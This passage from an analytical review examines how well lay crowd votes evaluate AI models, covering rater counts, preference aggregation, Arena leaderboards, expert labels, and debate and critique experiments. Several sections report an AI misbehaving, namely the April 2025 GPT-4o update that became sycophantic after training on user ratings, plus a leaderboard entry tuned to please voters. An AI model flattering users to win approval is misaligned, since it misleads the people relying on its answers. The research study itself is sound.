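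Mechanical Turk looks much worse. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones on both platforms in the summer of 2025. Judging mainly by what people pasted, they suspected AI help in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They had only about 50 people in each of these groups and no independent proof of AI use. They also looked at written answers, which give workers more reason to ask a chatbot than a click does. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes another analysis in which chatbots appeared to have produced 16% of the Mechanical Turk data. The two studies counted different things, but both give developers reason to worry about votes bought there.

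Copying a chatbot's verdict could make a non-expert's vote more accurate, because a good model may answer pharmacology questions better than the rater can. But a second vote copied from the same chatbot adds no information, and the developer could have obtained the verdict directly from the model.

### How many raters to ask about each item

A developer who can pay for 1,000 votes can collect one vote on each of 1,000 items or ten on each of 100. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a post on Google's research site, Korn and Welty (2026) write that items usually get one to five raters, but reliable results often need more than ten.

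The evidence comes from *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology. The researchers built a simulator from existing ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and tweets about jobs. It generates ratings for humans, for a model A that follows the same probabilities as the humans, and for a model B with some added noise. They then looked for the number of raters per item that best revealed A as the better model.

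They compared several ways of scoring the models. One checks whether the model's most common verdict matches the human majority. Another, total variation, compares the full distribution of the model's ratings with that of the human ratings. The figures below are the best numbers of raters per item at the smallest budget that gave a significant result.

| Ratings | Majority verdict, by significance test | Full spread, by significance test | Full spread, by narrowest margin of error |
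|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 1 | 120 | 5 |
| Chatbot safety | 1 | 80 | 7 |
| Offensive language | 2 | 140 | 7 |
| Job tweets, first question | 1 | 40 | 8 |
| Job tweets, third question | 100 | 240 | 1 |

The advice to use more than ten raters per item therefore applies to measuring how opinion is divided. Korn and Welty also point out that one or two raters per item usually worked best when only the majority verdict was needed. Even when measuring how opinion is divided, the number of raters needed changes if the developer wants a narrow margin of error instead of a significant test result.

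The largest numbers of ratings per comment are also impractical. At 120 ratings per comment, 1,000 ratings cover only eight comments, and few people would trust a benchmark that small. Pandita and colleagues did not check their results by collecting new ratings, and none of their datasets contains votes that choose between two answers.

Other studies disagree about how many ratings each item needs, partly because their goals differ. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) recommends spending the budget on more items, because rating every document once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half of them twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could be worthwhile. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tests whether an AI judge can replace human raters. On six datasets with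 low human agreement, 49 of its 55 results were the same with three raters per item as with ten.

Evaluations need more raters when raters carry their habits from one item to the next, as a harsh rater does. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulated such habits, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 for chatbot safety and from 9 to 20 for toxic comments, although the scoring methods differed from those in the table.

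All of these studies examine whether a result can be repeated. In Pandita and colleagues' simulator, the human ratings are the standard by definition, so the simulator can't show whether the humans are right.

### One score for a divided crowd

Most preference data go into a Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every rater chooses according to the same hidden scores plus random noise. If 60 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B, the model puts A ahead by about 0.4 log-odds. The result is the same whether everyone was nearly indifferent or 60 people firmly preferred A and 40 firmly preferred B.

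In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what happens when a reward model is fitted to votes from raters who differ in ways the model can't see. They call these differences hidden context, which can include a rater's income, mood or understanding of the instructions. A rater's knowledge of medicine fits the definition too. They proved that, with unlimited votes on randomly chosen pairs, the fitted scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each candidate by how often it beats the others on average.

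The Borda count can favour an answer that most people rank second. Suppose answer A is short and reassuring, B advises asking a pharmacist, and C gives the same advice as B at rambling length. Sixty raters prefer A to B and B to C. The other forty care most about caution, so they prefer B to C and C to A.

| Answer | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Average |
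|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer A. If C were instead a rambling version of A that everyone ranked just below A, then A would win with an average of 80% and B would get 40%, though nobody's opinion of A or B would have changed. The ranking of A and B therefore depends on which other answers the developer included, and anyone who sees only the scores would not know that the raters disagreed.

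Siththaranjan and colleagues give another example, about students using a chatbot for help with college applications. Most come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose the information lowers satisfaction by 1 point for 80% of students and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%. Including it raises average satisfaction by 3.2 points, but students would vote against it four to one, so training on their votes would teach the chatbot to leave it out.

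Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the scores rank answers by average benefit if hidden differences affect every answer in the same way, as random noise would. But they proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from choices alone, however many votes it has, because a choice records which answer someone preferred but not by how much. They also warned that giving more weight to strong feelings could be dangerous, since a few extreme raters could then dominate.

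Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on Anthropic's 2022 data, where some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets preferred the harmful reply for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick chatbots into misbehaving. When the researchers scored each answer by the bottom of its predicted range, one version of their model preferred the harmful reply for 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method needs no extra labels and can identify answers that divide raters, but it can't show whether the pharmacist is in the larger or the smaller group.

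Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, similarly trained AI judges to predict what share of people would prefer each answer. Google's Gemini model, playing randomly chosen characters, stood in for the people, so the results are evidence that the training works but not that it captures real people's disagreements.

### Finding out whose votes to trust

A simple majority vote gives every rater the same weight. In the late 1970s, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate each rater's reliability without knowing any of the correct answers. The usual version starts by treating the majority verdicts as correct and calculating how often each rater departs from them. It then recalculates the verdicts, giving reliable raters more weight, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues,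 2024) reviews this method and the many later ones based on it.

With two options and independent errors, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability *p* is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A pharmacist who is right 90% of the time then counts as much as five or six raters who are right 60% of the time. Votes from someone who is usually wrong are also useful, because the method counts them in reverse.

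This requires a record of who cast each vote, and raters who overlap on many items. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, point out that public preference datasets typically lack one or both. They tested a related method on votes about simulated robots' movements. It usually beat a simple majority vote, especially when some raters were much better than others. However, their raters were also simulated and mostly made mistakes independently of one another.

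Estimating raters' accuracy from how often they agree fails when most of them make the same mistake. If most raters trust a confident tone, the calculation will rate them as accurate and give less weight to a pharmacist who disagrees. Dawid and Skene's basic model also assumes that each rater has the same error rates on every item, so a cardiologist's votes on tax law would count as much as her votes on heart rhythm.

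In 2017, Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed a way to find the right answer when only a minority of raters know it. Raters give their own answer and also predict how others will answer. The method selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one chosen more often than raters predicted. Suppose 60 of 100 raters say the ibuprofen is safe and expect 85% of people to agree. The other 40 say it is unsafe because they know about the risk to the kidneys, but they expect 70% to say it is safe because most people haven't heard of that risk. The average prediction is 79% for "safe" and 21% for "unsafe". Since 40% chose "unsafe", more than the predicted 21%, the method selects that answer.

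In tests on 490 questions, the rule made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting. It relies on informed people knowing that their knowledge is uncommon, and it can't help if nobody in the crowd is informed. It also needs several raters to answer a second question on every item, predicting how others will answer, and ordinary preference datasets don't contain these predictions.

The most direct repair is to pay for some expert labels. In *Efficient Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels*, Corbett-Davies, Nguyen and Weinsberg (2026) introduced Maven, a statistical model for yes-or-no tasks that combines a few expert labels with many from a crowd. They found that its estimates of an AI model's performance were less biased than estimates from the crowd alone and varied less than estimates from the experts alone. Meta uses Maven to measure models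 in its products.

A simpler calculation than Maven's shows why both groups help. Suppose a crowd accepts 80% of 10,000 medical answers as correct. Pharmacists check 200 of them at random and accept 60%, while the crowd accepted 80% of the same 200. Subtracting this 20-point difference from the crowd's 80% for all 10,000 answers gives an estimate of 60%. The pharmacists' labels alone would give a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. Adding the crowd's labels reduces it to between 5 and 6 points if the crowd's only mistake is to accept some wrong answers.

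The 200 expert labels remove the crowd's bias from the average, which another 10,000 lay votes could not do. A developer would learn that about a quarter of the answers the crowd accepted are wrong, but would still need pharmacists, or some other check, to find out which ones.

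## Votes in public leaderboards and product feedback

Most of the studies so far used a few hundred raters and a task that researchers designed. Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, collects votes in ordinary use and on a much larger scale. In June 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes, up from about 240,000 votes in January 2024. It is now a company with annualised revenue of $100 million. According to its *FAQ*, it earns money by selling evaluations to businesses, including AI developers.

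Anyone can vote on Arena. In its FAQ, Arena lists enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, and says that good evaluations reflect "lived experience, not just expert opinion". Votes cast with the models' names showing don't count towards the rankings. In *How It Works*, Arena tells visitors to decide "which answer best fits your needs". Visitors can follow that instruction by giving a preference, without checking whether either answer is true.

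These voters select themselves, first by visiting the site and then by deciding to vote. Arena's June total was 700 million conversations, roughly nine for every vote, although some of its modes have no voting. If people vote mainly when one answer is obviously better, the hard cases will be mostly missing from the data. The votes also don't show how visitors who didn't vote would have chosen.

Arena still fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes. Its leaderboards also show a "rank spread", the range of positions a model could plausibly hold (Arena, 2026).

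### Votes that nobody cast

Since July 2026, Arena has been able to score a new model before anyone votes on it. Its AutoEval system uses a reward model that Arena trained on millions of past votes. AutoEval takes prompts and answers from real battles and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model then scores each new answer against an old one and converts the difference into a fractional vote. Arena combines these votes with human votes on other models, and labels the result "AutoEval" until enough people have voted on the new model.

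Arena tested AutoEval on models released after April 2026. Its scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with scores from live voting. When two models were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval picked the higher-scoring one more than 90% of the time. At a 10-point gap, the higher-scoring model wins only about 51% of battles.

The correlation is impressive and means that the crowd's taste is very regular. But both sides of the comparison are votes, so it doesn't measure whether the voters were right. Arena also reports that its reward model predicts people's choices 8–10% more accurately than leading language models acting as judges. Voters are evidently responding to something that those judges weigh differently, which could be a real merit that the judges fail to detect or a habit of style that they ignore.

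### Expert questions

In November 2025 the company launched Arena Expert, a leaderboard limited to the hardest prompts from expert users. It also has occupational leaderboards, which use prompts associated with particular professions. The person who writes a prompt on Arena also casts the vote, so selecting prompts written by experts should select experts' votes too.

Rankings on expert prompts differ a good deal from the general ranking. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared the two for 139 models in December 2025. On general prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were practically tied, at 1460 and 1465. On expert prompts, Claude scored 1545 and Grok scored 1440. That 105-point gap means Claude would win about 65% of battles between them. Versions of GPT-4o scored 29 to 39 points lower with experts than with general users.

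LMArena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards. The gaps could equally arise because some models are worse at hard questions, which any attentive reader might notice. The expert and lay votes differ in both the prompts and the voters, so the scores can't show which explanation is right. A fair test would have lay voters judge the same prompts and responses as the experts.

It is also unclear how much expertise the people counted as experts have. Neither the analysis nor Arena's help page mentions checking credentials, and a student can submit an expert prompt by pasting in an exam question without being able to judge the answer. Arena's older "Hard Prompts" category has less to do with expertise. Arena grades prompts on criteria such as specificity and domain knowledge, keeps the roughly 20% that meet at least six criteria, and ranks the models by ordinary users' votes.

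### A check against careful readers

Chatbot Arena's founders, Chiang and colleagues, compared some of its votes with the judgements of graduate students at Berkeley, who rejudged 160 random battles between GPT-4 Turbo and each of two weaker models. These "experts" did not know which model had written which answer. They were told to check facts carefully with a search engine, and they took three to five minutes per battle.

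| GPT-4 Turbo against | Voters and expert 1 | Voters and expert 2 | The two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality. They attribute most of the experts' disagreements to prompts without a single right answer, and most of the remaining gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

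The raw percentages overstate how well the voters judged, because GPT-4 Turbo was much the better model. Expert 1 preferred it to Llama 89.4% of the time, so someone who always chose GPT-4 Turbo without reading the answers would have agreed with expert 1 in about 89% of those battles. The actual voters agreed in 72.8%. Using the share of wins that each group gave GPT-4 Turbo, I calculate kappas between voters and experts of about −0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The two experts' kappas with each other are about 0.5 and 0.2. Ties could change these figures, and kappa is unstable when one option wins most of the time, but the figures are well below strong agreement.

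The voters nonetheless ranked the models correctly. They preferred GPT-4 Turbo in 81.2% of its battles with Llama and 76.3% of those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. We would expect this from Condorcet's theorem, as long as the voters' errors don't all point the same way.

The check is weaker evidence about expertise than its name suggests, because the students were not specialists in the prompts' subjects. It mainly compared quick readings with slow ones. Chiang and colleagues expected Arena's users at the time to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, but a site with 10 million monthly users may attract less knowledgeable people.

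### Stricter voters, stable choices

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, a much larger analysis of Arena data, works as a repeat test of the whole crowd because the models being compared did not change. It examined 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Within the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that voters often compared in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

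The voters' standards had apparently risen. The increase appeared when the researchers followed the same voters over time, and also among newcomers, who were stricter from their first recorded vote if they arrived later. It remained after controls for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts. Having just seen a strong model did not make a voter harsher, so the change seems to come from long experience with better AI. (The researchers identified voters by network address, so one "voter" may be a household or an office.)

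The voters' choices between answers were steadier. In 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. This is encouraging for lay raters, because whatever their criteria were for telling the better model from the worse one, they kept using them while their opinion of both models fell. But a stable bias towards long answers would produce the same result, so the finding supports only the first of the four tests, a settled view.

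It also suggests that developers should trust comparisons more than ratings of single answers, because a thumbs-down from 2024 doesn't mean the same thing as one from 2023. The researchers removed most of this drift by measuring it on other unchanged models over the same months, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

### Checking the winners' facts

For nearly all of Arena's votes, nobody has established which answer was correct. This is the main difference between field data and the experiments on reading and programming. In July 2026 Arena tried to address part of this problem by introducing a second score, for factual accuracy. Its staff acknowledged that checking facts is slow and that votes may not always reflect factual accuracy.

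Software extracts from each answer the claims that someone could check on the web, and AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the "factuality battle". Arena has processed over two million claims this way, from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles. In the text battles, answers contained five claims on average, and 87% of the claims were true. If errors fell at random, about half of answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim, so voters must often choose between flawed answers.

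Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' factuality and preference scores, and called the two "largely orthogonal". Claude models tended to do better on preference, and OpenAI's newest models on factuality. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply as factuality counted for more.

This is the most direct evidence from a leaderboard that popularity is a poor guide to accuracy, but it doesn't prove that voters fail to notice errors. A model can be accurate by saying little, and voters are right to mark down an answer that avoids the question. A long answer can be more useful than a short one and still contain more mistakes. The correlation also compares whole models, so to learn whether voters notice errors, Arena would have to report how often they choose the more accurate of two otherwise similar answers. The labels come from AI systems, which can still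 be wrong even though Arena calibrated them on verified examples.

Users can now switch on a combined ranking in which facts count for 25% by default. The standard leaderboard leaves them out.

### Style control and Llama 4

Arena had already tried to correct for one known weakness of its voters. Its method, style control, adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + s × d))

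Here *d* is the difference between the two answers in some feature, such as length, and *s* is how strongly that feature sways voters across the site. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes longer answers and wins 60% of the time. The ordinary formula rates that model 0.4 higher. If votes on other pairs show that the extra length alone adds 0.4, the corrected formula attributes the whole lead to length and rates the models equally.

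In 2024, LMArena reported the results of its first analysis controlling for response length and markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type). Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose in the ranking, while the smaller GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, which had been getting some of their votes for presentation, fell below most of the leading models.

Style control can overcorrect, since longer answers sometimes win by containing more useful information. It also doesn't adjust for a confident tone or invented statistics, which have no simple measure. Arena doesn't consider rewarding style a mistake, because communicating well matters in a chat, and is more concerned about style that hides errors.

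In April 2025, Meta showed how much a developer can gain on a leaderboard by tuning a model to please voters. It entered a version of its new Llama 4 Maverick model that took second place, but released a different version to the public. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model "to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of its battles, tightened its rules and added the public version, which ranked around thirty places lower.

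The voters had not necessarily made a mistake. Arena asked which answer they preferred, and they preferred the customised model's. The mistake was to read the result as a measure of general ability, since two versions of one model presumably know much the same things. (*The Leaderboard Illusion* makes a separate complaint, that large companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best, and Arena replied that it stands by the platform's integrity.)

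### Two votes out of 57,477

The finding about Arena that sounds worst for its voters is that removing just two of 57,477 votes was enough to make two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) reported this in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, after looking for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader.

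In both of those votes, a version of GPT-4 lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Upsets like these have a large effect because each result moves a Bradley-Terry score in proportion to how surprising it is. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score 19 times as much as a win raises it. An AI judge rated both votes as untypical of what most users would prefer. Tamara Broderick, the senior researcher, suggests in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that the voters may have mis-clicked or not been paying attention. The voters may also have been right, since a weak model sometimes gives the better answer.

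But a lead that two votes can reverse is mainly a sign that the leaders were nearly level. If two models had met 1,001 times and one had won 501 to 500, removing two of its wins would put the other ahead, even if every voter were a professor of the subject in question. The same study contains three good reasons for reading the result this way:

- In professional basketball, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. A game has a final score, so no voter's ignorance can be responsible.
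- When AI judges replaced the human voters on Chatbot Arena prompts, removing nine of 49,938 verdicts changed the leader.
- Pairs of models with closer scores were easier to reverse.

Removing votes at random had much less effect. Arena's top model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials when the researchers removed 1% of the votes, or about 575, and in 97% of trials when they removed 0.1%. Arena's usual ranking, which lets close models share a place, was also somewhat harder to change, as it took 29 votes to alter the set of models in first place.

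One leaderboard in the study was much harder to overturn. MT-bench ranks six models on 80 prepared questions, and changing the leader required removing 92 of its 3,355 human votes. Huang and colleagues think its expert raters and careful questions are the likely reason. The raters were 58 people, mostly graduate students, according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). I doubt their expertise explains much of the difference, because the MT-bench ranking was also fairly robust with AI judges, where changing the leader required removing 40 of 2,400 verdicts. The questions and the small number of models probably matter more.

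A robust ranking would not show that voters are informed, because a bias shared by nearly all of them could also give one system a wide lead.

### Whether experts would do better

Arena's founders had practical reasons for relying on the public. ZDNet Korea describes a paper by Sam Hind, a researcher at the University of Manchester, that includes their account. Ion Stoica recalled that they asked experts to evaluate the models, but almost all declined for lack of time. The team also considered AI judges, but found that they favoured long answers and were weak at mathematics and reasoning. Anastasios Angelopoulos also argued on principle that people can have valuable opinions without a doctorate, and he thinks the world is turning against experts as the final judges of everything.

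Stoica's point explains how Arena began, but it isn't a reason to think lay votes are as good as expert ones. It is also less persuasive now. Yang and colleagues persuaded practising lawyers to take part in their study, and a company with Arena's revenue could presumably pay for some experts' time. Angelopoulos is right about many of the things people ask chatbots. A nurse or a parent may be a better judge than a professor of whether advice is usable, and LMArena makes a similar argument in calling preferences "subjective, diverse, and complex". But whether ibuprofen strains the kidneys is a factual question, and these arguments don't help a voter answer it.

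Hind's criticism is about incentives more than competence. According to ZDNet Korea, he argues that leaderboards turn AI development into a competition for attention, in which small changes in rank look like progress and a single number represents a model's value regardless of what the model is meant to do.

Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, contrasts Arena's votes with its own APEX benchmarks, in which experts grade professional tasks in fields such as law and medicine. It considers Arena useful for comparing general-purpose models but not for measuring what they can do, and suggests using Arena to make a shortlist and APEX to test the models on it. The distinction is sound, but Mercor profits when developers decide that lay votes are not enough.

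Scale AI, which also sells human data, runs a rival leaderboard called SEAL Showdown. It uses pairwise votes too, but Scale Labs knows more about who is voting. Scale Labs took users' latest job titles from their résumés and sorted them into twelve professions. Its analysis covered 108,176 prompts from side-by-side comparisons. Users could always skip a vote.

A March 2026 copy of Scale AI's ranking shows between about 7,400 and 23,800 votes per model. The version of Llama 4 Maverick without Meta's customisation was joint 25th of the 26 models listed. The chat version of GPT-5.2 shared first place with Gemini 3 Flash, while a version of GPT-5.2 that reasons at greater length came 11th. On Arena's expert prompts, by contrast, models that reason before answering gained a median of 15 points over their general score, and other models lost nine.

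These rankings cover different dates, prompts and models, so they can't show which pool judges better. Knowing a voter's profession is useful only when it matches the question. An accountant's profession helps a lot in interpreting her vote on a tax calculation, but not her vote on a recipe. Scale could test this by comparing votes inside and outside each voter's field. Arena's public data would not allow that comparison, because LMArena promises in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to share every vote behind the public leaderboard with the models' identities, but not the voters'.

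### The GPT-4o update

Users' ratings also influence products directly, and OpenAI has described a case where this went wrong. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the chatbot had become absurdly flattering, and on 28 April OpenAI began to withdraw the update.

OpenAI gave its fullest explanation on 2 May, in a post called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that this signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, its account doesn't establish how much of the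 flattery came from the ratings.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good. So did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users got the update while others kept the old version, and those who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy among those it used to approve releases. It gave more weight to the favourable user results than to the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

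The testers were experts in how models behave, not in subjects like medicine or law. Their unease resembles the skilled intuition that Kahneman and Klein described. But this is only one case, and companies have less reason to publish cases where testers' worries proved unfounded.

Lay users also helped expose the problem, posting examples of the flattery and mocking it within days. Flattery is easier to see through when it is aimed at someone else, and people reading these posts had time to compare many replies, whereas those who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down were judging one reply to their own message. In its first post about the episode, on 29 April, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

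OpenAI then said it would treat behavioural problems, such as sycophancy, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good, and would give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and to let volunteers try some updates before everyone else.

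## Experiments that inform raters before they vote

An informed judgement should stay the same when the rater learns more. Researchers can test this across many raters by giving some of them a source, a critique or an opposing argument and comparing their verdicts with those of raters who got no help. If the help makes verdicts more accurate, developers can also use it to improve the ratings they collect.

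The most useful experiments use questions with correct labels, which show whether the help informed the raters or misled them.

### Sources and explanations

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people on Prolific whether claims were true. Other crowdworkers had written the claims from Wikipedia, trying to fool readers. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, with one of five kinds of help.

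| What people saw | All claims | Where ChatGPT was right | Where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's case for and against | about 69% | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% |

Each percentage is the share of judgements that were correct. The two marked "about" are calculated from the other columns, given that ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims.

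The paragraphs and the explanations each improved accuracy by about 15 points, so many of the unaided verdicts would have changed after a few minutes' reading. But people who read the explanations did slightly worse than if they had copied ChatGPT every time. When ChatGPT was wrong, they followed it about two-thirds of the time. Some said they trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic. Those who caught an error had most often noticed that the explanation contradicted itself, which doesn't require knowing the subject.

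Asking ChatGPT to argue both sides reduced this misplaced trust but also made people doubt its correct verdicts. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. ChatGPT simply asserted that he ranked third when arguing for the claim and said he ranked fifth when arguing against it, and readers had no way to tell which was right.

Reading the paragraphs was safer but slower, taking two and a half minutes per claim compared with one minute for reading an explanation. Arena's answers contain about five checkable claims each, so a voter reading the paragraphs would need about 25 minutes to check both answers in a pair.

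Si and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and had only 16 people in each group. A current model would make fewer mistakes, but their experiment can't show whether people would notice a larger share of them.

### Critiques of the answer

An assistant can also point out possible faults and leave the verdict to the rater. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested this at OpenAI with summaries that each covered one aspect of a longer text. Raters had no time limit and looked for flaws either alone or with eight critiques from a language model.

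Some of the summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to detect. Raters working alone found it 27% of the time, compared with 45% for those with critiques. The writers judged about the same share of raters' complaints valid in both groups (71% with critiques and 73% without), so the critiques didn't simply lead raters to complain more.

After reading critiques, raters also lowered their average score for machine-written summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The drop is weaker evidence that the first scores were uninformed, because reading eight complaints may make anyone harsher.

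Even with help, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that their models could recognise some poor answers without being able to describe what was wrong with them, so a rater can't assume an answer is good because the model didn't criticise it. The raters could also check each critique against the full text. Someone who reads "this answer ignores the risk to the kidneys" without such a text has to trust the critique or look it up.

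The researchers first had raters compare answers but found that harder to work with, so their results don't directly concern pairwise votes. In 2024 OpenAI extended the approach to computer code with a model called CriticGPT. OpenAI reported that people using the model wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did by itself.

### Debate before a lay judge

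In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers while a person judges. They hoped a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute. In the ibuprofen case, the model defending B would point out the risk to the kidneys, and the model defending A would have to respond in front of the visitor.

The best-known positive result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time after reading debates and 60% of the time unaided, according to a review, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024). Letting judges interject between rounds made little difference.

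Only the debaters could read the source text, so much of the 28-point gain may have come from judges learning what the text contained, information a search engine could also have provided. It is less clear whether debate helps a judge who has the facts but lacks the skill to assess them.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews several disappointing results on whether debate helps judges. In a 2022 study, short debates did not improve judges' accuracy on reading questions. In a 2024 study where debaters had no private information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. A 2026 study found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

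Khan and colleagues also compared debate with a single adviser who argues for one answer, right or wrong. When the judges were AI models, more persuasive debaters made them more accurate, while a more persuasive adviser made them less accurate. The adviser resembles a chatbot trained on approval, because nobody is assigned to contradict either.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast among human judges. Among people with mainstream views on COVID-19, debate raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1%, while a single adviser lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%. Debate helped people who began as sceptics less, though it reduced their overconfidence.

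Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people on subjects that few of them knew well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants were deliberately given a false belief about the subject at the start, so the initial scores don't represent what the public knows. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, which had a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy was almost unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

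This is good evidence that many first verdicts would change after the judge read an argument, but weaker evidence that debate works better than an adviser. The debate group started ten points lower, so some of its gain may have come from unlucky guessers doing better the second time. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people. With groups that small, a nine-point difference in final accuracy would arise by chance roughly one time in four. Judges who read a debate still chose the wrong statement more than 40% of the time.

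Combining the judges' votes and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

### Practice with feedback

These kinds of help have to accompany every vote. Training raters beforehand could avoid this if they retain what they learn. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was the human one. Half the participants learned after each pair whether they had been right, while the rest learned only their overall result at the end.

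People who received feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who did not. The feedback group's odds of being right rose by about 5% with each pair, while the other group did not improve.

The group without feedback tended to assume that the passage they found easier to read was written by a human, and they had no way to discover that this was a mistake. Participants who got feedback relied on this cue less. Those who didn't were wrong most often at the highest level of confidence, where they did worse than chance.

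Kahneman and Klein would have predicted the improvement, since prompt, clear feedback is one of their conditions for skilled intuition. But the experiment doesn't show whether the skill lasts without feedback or carries over to other models, because the feedback continued to the end and every machine passage came from the same model. The participants were also mostly young and highly educated.

Recognising AI text is a different task from judging its quality, and the researchers already had the correct labels because they knew who had written each passage. To train raters on medical answers, a developer would first have to pay pharmacists to label the practice items correctly. That could still be worthwhile, because one set of practice items can train any number of raters.

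### Beliefs about the system

Raters may also need to know what a system can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short route along a cliff edge or a long one inland. The short route is better if the car drives perfectly, but if it sometimes swerves, a rater who prefers that route is training the car to risk driving off the cliff.

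They derive a limit on the damage in a simplified setting:

loss in performance ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

Here δ is the largest error in the rater's belief about how well things will go after an action, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before. When γ is 0.9, an error in belief can cause a loss up to ten times as large as the error. The proof assumes that raters always choose according to their beliefs and that the system follows their preferences exactly.

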